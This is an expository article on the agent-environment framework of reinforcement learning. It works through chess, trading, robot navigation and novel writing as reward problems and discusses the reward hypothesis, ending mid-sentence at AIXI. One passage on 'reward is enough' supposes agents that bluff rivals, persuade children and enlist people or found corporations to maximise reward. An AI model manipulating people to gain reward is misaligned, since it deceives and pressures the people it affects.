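# Tasks as reward maximisation: the agent-environment framework of reinforcement learning

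## The agent, the environment and the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Its algorithms are based on describing a task as an interaction between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent and returns observations and rewards in response. The agent succeeds to the extent that it collects reward. Researchers have described problems as different as playing backgammon and running a chemical vat in this form, and some hold that every goal fits it.

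### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses a hole of golf as an example. The player, who is the agent, observes where the ball lies and chooses a club and a swing. Where the ball lands depends partly on skill and partly on luck. The player then observes the ball's new position and receives a reward of −1 for the stroke. This repeats until the ball drops into the hole.

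In every task in the framework, the agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and receives the next observation and a reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper about how much of intelligence reward maximisation can explain, writes this loop as a pair of functions. Both use the history, H, the sequence of observations and actions so far.

Aₜ = α(Hₜ)

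Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ)

The agent is a function that turns the history into an action, A. The environment is another function, which turns the history, the latest action and possibly some randomness, η, into the next observation, O. Silver and colleagues treat the reward as a special observation, a single number that measures progress towards the goal.

There are few limits on what goes into the slots. An action can be the voltage on a robot arm's motor or the decision to go to graduate school, and a time step is simply the gap between one decision and the next. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make some useful chemical. The agent there receives a list of sensor readings and ingredients, and it sets a target temperature and a stirring rate. Its reward is the rate at which the chemical comes out. Observations and actions can be as long and as structured as the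 designer likes, but the reward is always one number. (A robot's own motors and sensors fall on the environment's side of the line, since the agent is only the part that decides.)

### State, policy and what the agent can see

A history gets longer with every step, so an agent needs something more compact to act on. A state is a summary of the history that is enough to predict what follows each action. If two histories lead to the same summary, any given action must give each possible next observation the same probability after both. Researchers call this the Markov property, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In golf, the position of the ball has this property, because how the ball got there makes no difference to the next stroke.

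Sutton and Barto point out that the Markov property restricts the state, which summarises the history, and not the world itself. If a summary lacks the property, one can add more information to it. The whole history always has the property, but it makes a poor state because it never recurs, so an agent can never benefit from having been in the same state before.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. It can be a lookup table or a long computation.

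When the agent observes the state directly, the task is a Markov decision process. To specify one, a designer lists the states and actions and gives the dynamics, p(s′, r | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. Sutton and Barto do this for a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The two states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. To complete the description, the designer needs only the probability of each change of charge and the average number of cans collected by searching and by waiting. The layout of the office and the habits of the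 people in it affect the task only through these numbers.

Often the agent can't see the environment's state and gets only partial or noisy evidence of it. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different move. The fully observed case is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

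The textbook way to handle partial observation is for the agent to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each place it might be. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The belief state has the Markov property, so the agent can treat it as its state when choosing actions. However, this method requires a full model of how the environment works, and Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" even with such a model. Sutton and Barto do not recommend the method as an approach to artificial intelligence. Working systems generally use a rougher summary, such as the last few observations or a learned memory.

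### Return and value

An agent receives a stream of rewards, and comparing two streams takes a single figure for each. That figure is the return, the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An episode is one run of the task from a starting situation to an end. If an episode brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 0.81. If the reward of 1 had come first, the return would have been 1. Working backwards is often easier, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it. With the rewards in their original order, this gives 1 at the last step, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 at the start.

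Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. The first is that if a task never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, whereas a steady reward of 1 per step with γ at 0.9 adds up to exactly 10. The second is that discounting favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Murphy adds that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction stops at each step. With γ at 0.95, the agent would last about 20 steps on average, which is two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

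Since chance affects most tasks, the same policy can produce a different return on each run. What matters is the average over all the ways things could go, the expected return. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted return from that state onwards:

vπ(s) = Eπ[ Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s ]

Golf illustrates the difference between reward and value. Every stroke brings a reward of −1, however good or bad it is. The quality of the stroke is reflected only in the value of the position where the ball stops. With no discounting, that value is minus the number of strokes still to come. In Sutton and Barto's example, a player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6 under that policy. The best policy takes two drives and a putt, which gives the tee a value of −3.

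### What makes one policy better than another

One policy is more successful than another exactly when its expected return is higher. The elegance of the play, the effort behind it and the reasons for each move affect this comparison only if they change the rewards.

One policy may have a higher expected return than another from some states and a lower one from others. Sutton and Barto therefore call a policy at least as good as another only if its expected return is at least as high from every state. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy, and a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one. Murphy instead averages expected return over the possible starting states, which gives each policy a single score.

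One of the textbook's exercises shows how literally to take this. A designer wants a robot to escape a maze quickly and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, the robot escapes no faster than before. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner.

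Because the objective is expected reward, a policy that always returns 5 ranks equally with one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. A designer who wants the agent to avoid risk has to build that preference into the reward. Silver and colleagues say that a reward signal can represent risk-averse or risk-seeking preferences.

### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Sutton and Barto call tasks that end, such as games, episodic tasks. The total reward is usually an adequate objective for these. Continuing tasks, such as running a factory process, have no natural end, so the designer must either discount future rewards or use the average reward per step.

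Some tasks can be treated either as a series of episodes or as one endless task. In pole-balancing, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole from falling over. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Alternatively, the designer can treat balancing as one endless task, with a reward of −1 at each fall and discounting, so that later falls count for less. In both versions, the agent gets the most reward by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

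The choice isn't always so harmless. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, the task never ends, and the agent has only one decision to make. It goes left or right, returns to where it started and chooses again. Going left gives a reward of 1 at once and 0 on the way back. Going right gives 0 at once and 2 on the way back. The returns from the decision point are as follows.

| Objective | Always left | Always right | Better policy |
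|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Tie |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | Right |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | 1 | Right |

The environment and the rewards are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how the rewards are added up, and this changes which policy is more successful. The task therefore includes the objective as well as the environment and the reward signal.

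Sutton and Barto nevertheless argue that discounting has no place in defining some endless tasks. Suppose a policy is scored by its discounted return averaged over every step of an endless run, instead of from one chosen starting point. Each reward is then counted once at full weight, once multiplied by γ, once by γ² and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). The score is therefore the average reward times a constant, so γ cannot affect how policies rank. In the left-right task, right scores higher than left both when γ is 0.9 (10 against 5) and when γ is 0 (1 against 0.5).

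The argument is limited to agents that have to approximate because their environments are too large to treat each state separately. For someone at the decision point who cares about the return from there, a discount factor of 0 still gives a different answer than one of 0.9.

### The problem and the methods that solve it

None of these definitions depends on how the agent learns, or on whether it learns at all. Silver and colleagues define a reinforcement learning problem by an environment with a reward signal and a cumulative objective, which may be a finite sum, a discounted sum or an average. Any procedure that finds a good policy for that problem is a solution method. The term "reinforcement learning" refers to the problem, the solution methods and the field that studies them, and Sutton and Barto attribute many confusions to failing to distinguish the problem from the methods.

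Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between evolutionary and value-based methods with noughts and crosses. Both methods play the same imperfect opponent and are judged by how often they win. An evolutionary method fixes a policy, plays many games with it, counts the wins, and then tries variations on the policies that did well. A value-based method keeps a table estimating the chance of winning from each board position, with undecided positions starting at 0.5. During play, it moves the estimate for an earlier position a small fraction of the way towards the estimate for the position that followed. Sutton and Barto prefer the value-based method because it uses what happens during a game, while the evolutionary method uses only the result and gives credit even to moves that were never played.

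The distinction also matters because exact solutions are rare. If the dynamics are fully known, one can in principle calculate the optimal policy by solving a set of equations, one for each state, that relate the state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day, so practical methods approximate the solution. An agent may therefore do badly because its method is weak, even if the reward describes the task perfectly. It can also use a very strong method to maximise a reward that describes the task badly.

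Supervised learning gives a system examples labelled with the correct answer, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a reward for the action it took, which does not show whether another action would have earned more. Researchers have trained pole-balancing controllers both ways. In 1964 Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a controller with instruction from a teacher who could already balance the pole. Four years later Donald Michie and Roger Chambers gave theirs only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. Their system had to try pushes to find out what they did, and it had to work out which of many earlier pushes had caused the failure. The first difficulty is the trade-off between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the second the credit-assignment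 problem in 1961.

### Origins

The mathematics comes from operations research and control engineering in the 1950s. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced Markov decision processes and dynamic programming, which solves them using equations for the value of each state. Ronald Howard followed in 1960 with policy iteration, which he had devised to decide how the retailer Sears should mail its catalogues. Most of this work involved no learning because it assumed that the environment's dynamics were known.

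The idea of learning from reward came from animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that animals learn to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort. Alan Turing sketched a similar "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948. According to Sutton and Barto, few researchers were studying genuine trial-and-error learning by the 1960s and 1970s, partly because many had moved to supervised learning without noticing the difference.

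Sutton and Barto took the subject up again around 1980, and much of their early work went into showing that the two kinds of learning were distinct. The ACM gave them the 2024 Turing Award for the foundations they laid in a series of papers beginning in the 1980s (ACM, 2025). They credit Chris Watkins's 1989 work with fully joining dynamic programming to learning from experience. The formulation in their textbook keeps Bellman's states, actions and rewards, and still requires the designer to supply the reward, but it no longer requires anyone to know the dynamics in advance.

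## Chess, trading, robot navigation and novel writing as reward problems

To put a task into this framework, a designer must specify what the agent observes, what actions it can take, what the environment contains, what earns reward and when an episode ends. The table shows one set of choices for each of the four tasks, though other choices are possible in nearly every cell.

| | Chess | Trading | Robot navigation | Novel writing |
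|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The position, plus the parts of the game's history that affect the rules | Prices, cash and current holdings | A map of the surroundings, nearby people and the direction of the goal | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A legal move | How much of each asset to buy or sell | A speed and a rate of turn | The next word or passage |
| Environment | The board, the rules and the opponent | The market, its other traders and its fees | The ground, obstacles, people and the robot's own body | The page, and perhaps a reader |
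| Reward | The result, at the end of the game | Some measure of the change in wealth | A bonus for arriving, with penalties for collisions and time | No rule supplies one |
| End of episode | Checkmate, a draw or resignation | The end of the trading period | Arrival, a collision or a time limit | The finished text |

Most of these cells are easy to fill in. The rewards need more care, because altering them slightly can change which policy is best, even with everything else the same.

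### Chess

The best-known example of chess as a reward problem is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned the game by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and almost no other knowledge of chess.

AlphaZero needs to observe more than a picture of the board, because the picture alone lacks the Markov property. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A king also loses the right to castle once it has moved. Two boards that look identical can therefore have different futures, so AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions, both sides' castling rights, and counts of repetitions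 and of moves without progress. Its action is one of 4,672 conceivable moves, and it gives every illegal move a probability of zero.

In chess, the opponent is outside the agent, so it is part of the environment, and its reply is an event between one of the agent's moves and the next. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, with one network choosing the moves for both sides, so the environment became harder as the agent improved.

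AlphaZero receives a reward of +1 for winning a game, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every move before the end of the game earns 0, even one that captures a queen. To find good moves with so little feedback, AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network's output to choose which moves to explore. After the game, training shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves the simulations tried most often.

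AlphaZero started with random moves and played 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger match of 1,000 games, of which the program won 155 and lost 6. The paper also notes that the program would sacrifice pieces early for gains that came much later, which fits a reward that takes no account of material. The same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

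The other 839 games in the larger match were draws, so the value assigned to a draw matters a great deal. Suppose a player can either take a guaranteed draw or launch an attack that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses.

| Reward for win, draw, loss | Certain draw | Attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 0 | −0.2 | Draw |
| 1, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Draw |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Attack |
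| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Attack |

The top two rows always lead to the same choice, because doubling the scores in the second row and subtracting 1 gives the scores in the first. In both, the attack has to win more than half the time to be worth it. With football's three points for a win, it has to win more than a third of the time. If a draw is worth no more than a loss, any chance of winning makes the attack worth it.

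The laws of chess determine who has won, but they do not fix how many points each result is worth. FIDE's scores of 1, ½ and 0 for a win, draw and loss apply only where an event's own regulations set no others.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, maximised its probability of winning at Go, which was adequate because every game ended in a win or a loss. Chess also has draws, so the designers switched to maximising the expected result, which amounts to treating a draw as half a win. LCZero is a chess engine built along the same lines, and its *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that the program's evaluation of a position is then no longer a probability of winning. A position that is certain to end in a draw gets the same value, 0, as one that each side will win half the time, although a player who needed a win to take the tournament would much prefer the second.

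Chess engine programmers have long adjusted the value of a draw to suit the opponent. This adjustment, called the contempt factor, makes an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents and prefer them against stronger ones, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor*.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of whether AI models improve with experience, describes a more recent case. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 wrote a chess engine and revised it after seeing its games. One game reached the limit of 300 plies (a ply is a move by one side) and scored 0, the same as a loss. In the next version, the model made the engine value a draw more highly as the limit approached, from about half a pawn at ply 170 to nine pawns at ply 280. AlphaZero's designers also limited the length of games, but they scored games that reached the limit as draws, so AlphaZero had no such reason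 to finish before it.

### Trading

A chess game has only three possible results, whereas a trader's wealth is already a number. The designer must still choose which function of wealth to reward, and different functions can favour opposite decisions.

Suppose an agent is offered a bet that multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. If the reward is profit, the agent should accept, because the expected gain is 5%. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, a win earns ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and a loss earns ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511, for an average of about −0.053. The agent should then refuse, because refusing earns 0.

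The logarithm matters because successive gains and losses multiply. A win and a loss, in either order, turn 100 into 90. The four equally likely outcomes of two bets are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, as the expected gain of 5% per bet implies, but three of the four leave the agent poorer. As the number of bets grows, the average depends increasingly on a small share of very lucky runs, while the typical agent loses about 5% of its wealth per bet.

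Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, turned this bet into a reinforcement learning task in which the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth, F, to stake each time. To maximise expected profit, it should always stake everything. The expected growth in log wealth is

½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F),

which is highest when F is a quarter. At that stake, typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per bet. It stops growing if the agent stakes half its wealth, and shrinks if the agent stakes more.

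They then trained a standard learning algorithm once with each reward. They ran each trained policy 100 times, with each run starting at 100 and lasting 1,000 bets.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Growth in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The policy trained on profit seems to have failed even at making the most profit on average. However, 100 runs are too few to include the rare fortunes on which its average depends. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, well above the other policy's. It had the higher expected profit, and it still ruined most of the agents that followed it. (The policy trained on log wealth wasn't perfect either. A constant stake of a quarter would have given a median of nearly 50,000.)

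Real trades also have costs. Suppose a fee takes 2% of every stake. The expected gain on the stake falls from 5% to 3%, so an agent that maximises expected profit still stakes everything. For an agent that maximises expected log wealth, the best stake falls from 25% to about 15%. At a fee of 5%, neither agent should bet.

Large orders bring a further cost because they move the price against the trader. Suppose that this cost, as a share of the stake, rises in proportion to the stake and reaches 5% when the agent stakes all its wealth. If the expected profit before this cost is 5% of the stake, an agent that stakes a fraction F of its wealth expects a profit of 0.05F − 0.05F², as a fraction of wealth. This is highest when F is a half, so an agent still rewarded only for profit would now stake half its wealth instead of all of it.

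In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) studied how such costs affect agents that trade the stocks in the NASDAQ 100 index. In their main set-up, the agent observes its cash, its holdings, the latest daily returns and technical indicators. For each stock, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the environment converts into an order to sell or buy. The environment caps each holding and limits each order to a fraction of the day's trading volume.

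Their reward is neither profit nor log wealth. It is based on the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the volatility of returns:

reward = (D − η × Δ²) × s

D measures how much the latest day's return improves a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio. Δ is any increase that day in the drawdown, which is the portfolio's fall from its previous peak. η sets how heavily Δ counts, and s is a scaling factor. The same gain can earn different rewards on different days because D depends on earlier returns.

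Abbade and Costa compared two versions of the environment. One charged a flat fee of 0.1% on each trade. The other used a model that the financial mathematicians Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss developed, in which the cost of trading x shares is

ε x P + (½α + β) σ (x²/V) P.

P is the share price, V is the average daily volume and σ is the volatility. The constant ε accounts for the gap between buying and selling prices, while α and β set the size of the lasting and temporary effects on the price. Doubling an order doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The lasting effect also remains in the price the agent sees on later days, halving every five days.

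The best agent under the flat fee made a total return of 34% on data outside its training period. The same algorithm made 25% under the price-impact model, while a fund holding the index's stocks in equal weights returned 19%. The algorithm's volatility also fell under the price-impact model, from 19% to 15%, so its return relative to risk barely changed (a Sharpe ratio of 1.06 against 1.03). Another algorithm's return rose from 24% to 30% under the price-impact model. The amount the agents traded changed most. Before tuning, one agent spent $200,000 a day on trading costs under the flat fee and turned over 19% of its portfolio daily. Under the price-impact model, it spent $8,000 a day and turned over 1%.

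These returns are weak evidence that the agents would make money in practice. They come from a single test period and a fixed list of companies from about 2021. In a second set-up, which allowed borrowing and short selling, every agent did worse than the index fund. The change in trading behaviour is more informative, because a flat fee leaves out the cost that should discourage large orders.

### Robot navigation

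In navigation, the designer usually has to combine several rewards and penalties, and so has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash. Suppose that each step costs 1. A short path takes 4 steps and carries a 10% chance of a crash at its end, with a penalty of C. A safe path takes 8 steps. The expected returns are

short path: −4 − 0.1C

safe path: −8

The two paths are equally good when the crash penalty C is 40. The short path is better with a penalty of 10, at −5 against −8, but worse with a penalty of 100, at −14 against −8. With the map and the dangers unchanged, only the ratio of the crash penalty to the penalty per step determines which path is best, so halving both would leave the best path the same.

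If a crash ends the episode, the robot also loses the bonus for reaching the goal, so the safe path becomes better once the bonus and the crash penalty together exceed the penalty for 40 steps. *RVN-Bench* (2026), a set of test environments for robots that navigate by camera, gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for a collision and −0.01 per step, along with a reward for progress. The collision penalty equals the penalty for only 10 steps, which on its own would favour the short path in the example. Adding the lost bonus raises the total to 110 steps, which favours the safe path.

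*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to walk through crowds. The robot observes a map of the walkable ground within 10 metres, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people, its goal's location and its own previous action. It chooses a forward speed and a turning rate ten times a second.

To build the environment, they converted 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos into 6,075 short episodes. The robot can go where it likes, but the people retrace their recorded paths and do not react to it. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or collides with something, when the video runs out, or after 18 seconds. The reward has these terms:

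| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Coming within 0.3 metres of the goal | +5 |
| Collision with a person or with ground that isn't walkable | −5 |
| Each metre of progress towards the goal | +0.5 |
| Each time step | −0.01 |
| Moving backwards | −0.05 × speed |
| Abrupt change in the rate of turn | A small penalty that grows with the change |

Without discounting, the progress term adds up to the same total on every route to the goal. A robot that starts 15 metres away collects about 7.5 points whether it goes straight there or makes a detour, because it loses points whenever it moves away. The term gives the robot early feedback on whether it is heading the right way. The step penalty and, even more, the discount factor of 0.99 favour reaching the goal quickly. Each step of delay takes 1% off the value of the +5 bonus, or about 0.05, which is five times the step penalty.

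In 2,155 episodes from videos of cities that were not in the training set, the trained robot reached its goal in 92.6% and hit a person in 3.7%. In a separate simulator, where people react to the robot, it succeeded in 81.2% of 160 scenarios, compared with 75.0% for the best rival method. On a real four-legged robot it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for a conventional controller. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the results of all three tests agree, and the robot had no further training before the second and third.

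Wang and colleagues also changed the reward by adding a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of a person, which grew as the robot got closer. Collisions with people nonetheless rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of episodes, and the average time spent within 1.2 metres of somebody more than doubled. The overall success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.0%. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but the new reward may have made the task harder to learn.

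A designer can also change the task by changing what ends an episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a target among pillars. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and the version of the agent without the researchers' added safety reward ended up colliding every time. The researchers therefore let the tip of the arm pass through pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. This made learning possible, but it also meant that the arm could hit a pillar and still complete the task.

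*Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (Yin, Zhang and Shi, 2026) uses both rules in one task. A four-legged robot carries objects that can be much wider than its body. The episode ends if its body touches an obstacle, but if the load touches one, the robot only receives a penalty. The robot's sensors can't see the load, so it can learn the load's size only by bumping into things, and a single observation doesn't give the full state. In the final version, the robot estimates the load's size from a record of past bumps.

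The length of an episode can matter as much as what ends it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. If an episode is one trip, the direct route is better, with an expected return of about 89 against 80 for the safe route. If an episode covers many trips without discounting, the safe route has the higher expected total return from the 23rd trip onwards, because a destroyed robot earns nothing more. The designer could specify every reward correctly and still get the wrong behaviour by resetting the simulation with a new robot after each delivery.

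### Novel writing

Most parts of novel writing fit the framework more easily than chess does. The agent observes a prompt, such as a request for a crime novel set in Lisbon, and the text so far. Its action is to choose the next word, which the environment adds to the text to produce the next observation. The prompt and the text so far make up the complete history, so together they have the Markov property. The agent has no opponent whose replies it must predict, and it knows exactly how each action will change the text. The episode ends when the agent marks the text as finished or reaches a word limit.

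The designer could also let the agent write a passage or a chapter at a time, or go back and revise. The size of an action affects the return when rewards are discounted. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a 90,000-word novel and the discount factor is 0.99. If each action adds a word, the reward's value at the start of the book is multiplied by a number with almost 400 zeros after the decimal point. If each action adds one of 30 chapters, the multiplier is about 0.74.

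In chess, trading and robot navigation, unlike in novel writing, the designer can base the reward on outcomes that anyone can check. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, a trading account has a balance, and instruments can measure a robot's distance from its goal and detect a collision. The designer still has to decide how to value these outcomes, including what a draw is worth, whether to reward profit or log wealth, and how many steps of delay are as bad as a crash.

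Two finished manuscripts written for the same prompt are both permissible sequences of words, and the rules for adding words to a page do not determine which one wins.

A program can check a manuscript's length, its spelling and whether the story is set in Lisbon, but a dull novel can pass all these tests, and the agent would then get the same reward for it as for a good one. The number of copies sold seems closer to the trader's balance, but it also depends on the publisher, the cover and the advertising. Rewarding sales also means deciding that the novel's purpose is to sell, which the request for a crime novel set in Lisbon doesn't specify.

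In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues suggest using human feedback for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, and researchers have trained models to write stories with rewards based on readers' judgements. The reader is then part of the environment, and the agent has a reward to maximise. But that reward depends on the reader's opinion of the book, and another reader might have given a different one.

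## The view that every goal can be expressed as reward

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks that reward can express every goal, including writing a novel. His reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives is a good way to think about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits the wording to Sutton's 2004 statement and a 2017 statement by the computer scientist Michael Littman. The ambition dates back to at least 1992, when Sutton called reinforcement learning "the whole AI problem in a microcosm", as quoted in the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022).

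In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview, Sutton says that he took many years to become comfortable with the idea. Somebody who wants money, a big car, a house and good relationships seems to have several goals. Sutton thinks these are different strategies for getting one reward. A person who can't afford both the car and the house has to choose, and people make such choices all the time. (Critics who want more than one number dispute that this reveals a single scale.)

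The reward hypothesis matters most when combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal can be expressed as reward, then by this definition an agent that can maximise any reward is intelligent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions.

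The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues, Sutton among them, put forward in 2021. They propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. If a robot has to keep a kitchen clean, the reward hypothesis concerns whether a designer can express that goal as a reward, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns what the robot will be able to do once it is very good at collecting the reward. Either could be true without the other. A robot that maximised cleanliness might still have to learn to talk even if some human goals were impossible to write as reward, and it might never learn to talk even if every goal could be written that way.

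### One reward, many abilities

Silver and colleagues begin with a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It also has to bluff about where they are so that other squirrels don't steal them. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering or bluffing, but it needs to do both to avoid going hungry.

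The kitchen robot's reward is cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite glare, clutter and damage. It can get more reward if it understands conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and more still if it can persuade children to make less mess.

Thinking in terms of reward explains why an ability exists. An animal that wants to avoid being eaten has a reason to learn to tell crocodiles from logs, whereas a researcher who trains a system to do this specifies only the skill. It also explains how abilities come to work together. Go researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and found them hard to combine. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, learned them as a whole.

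Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would have this effect. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. To collect more, it might persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, invent machinery or found a corporation. The difficulty comes from the environment, so a squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same abilities as one that minimised its hunger.

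An agent in a rich world also needs to learn. An early human might have been born among polar bears or lions, and might have faced locusts, war or blindness. No brain could hold the knowledge for all these lives in advance, so each person had to learn what their own life required. Some knowledge must still be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn about lions by trial and error.

This argument is about what the best behaviour would require, and Silver and colleagues rely on the word "presumably" when they move from the squirrel's hunger to its abilities. Squirrels have long been hungry, but they have never built a machine to harvest nuts. The obvious explanation is that a squirrel's brain is small, and the best that a small brain can do takes much less intelligence than the best conceivable policy. So even if collecting the most pebbles requires a corporation, a real pebble collector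 may just use a bucket.

Silver and colleagues address this gap with a separate conjecture, that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. In the AIhub interview, Sutton says that reward is enough "for the problem", not for the solution. His interviewer, the psychologist Stephen Hanson, objects that an agent also needs a model of the world. Sutton agrees, but he thinks the agent builds the model because it needs one to get the reward.

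### Intelligence as average reward

If intelligence is skill at getting reward, one could measure it by putting an agent in many environments and adding up the reward it gets. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent has to find out what the goal is, but it may not understand language, so they used reward to convey the goal, as animal trainers do. The environment determines when the agent receives reward, so a description of the environment includes the goal.

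Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total never exceeds 1, so they need no discount factor. K is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it.

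Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

Suppose there were only three environments: two simple ones, with complexities of 3 and 4 bits, and chess, with a complexity of 10 bits (the true figure would be far higher). A specialist that earns 1 at chess and 0 elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each simple environment and 0 at chess scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/16, or about 0.094. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation.

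The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had proposed in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how it chooses its action at step k. With the variable for each operation in brackets, the rule is

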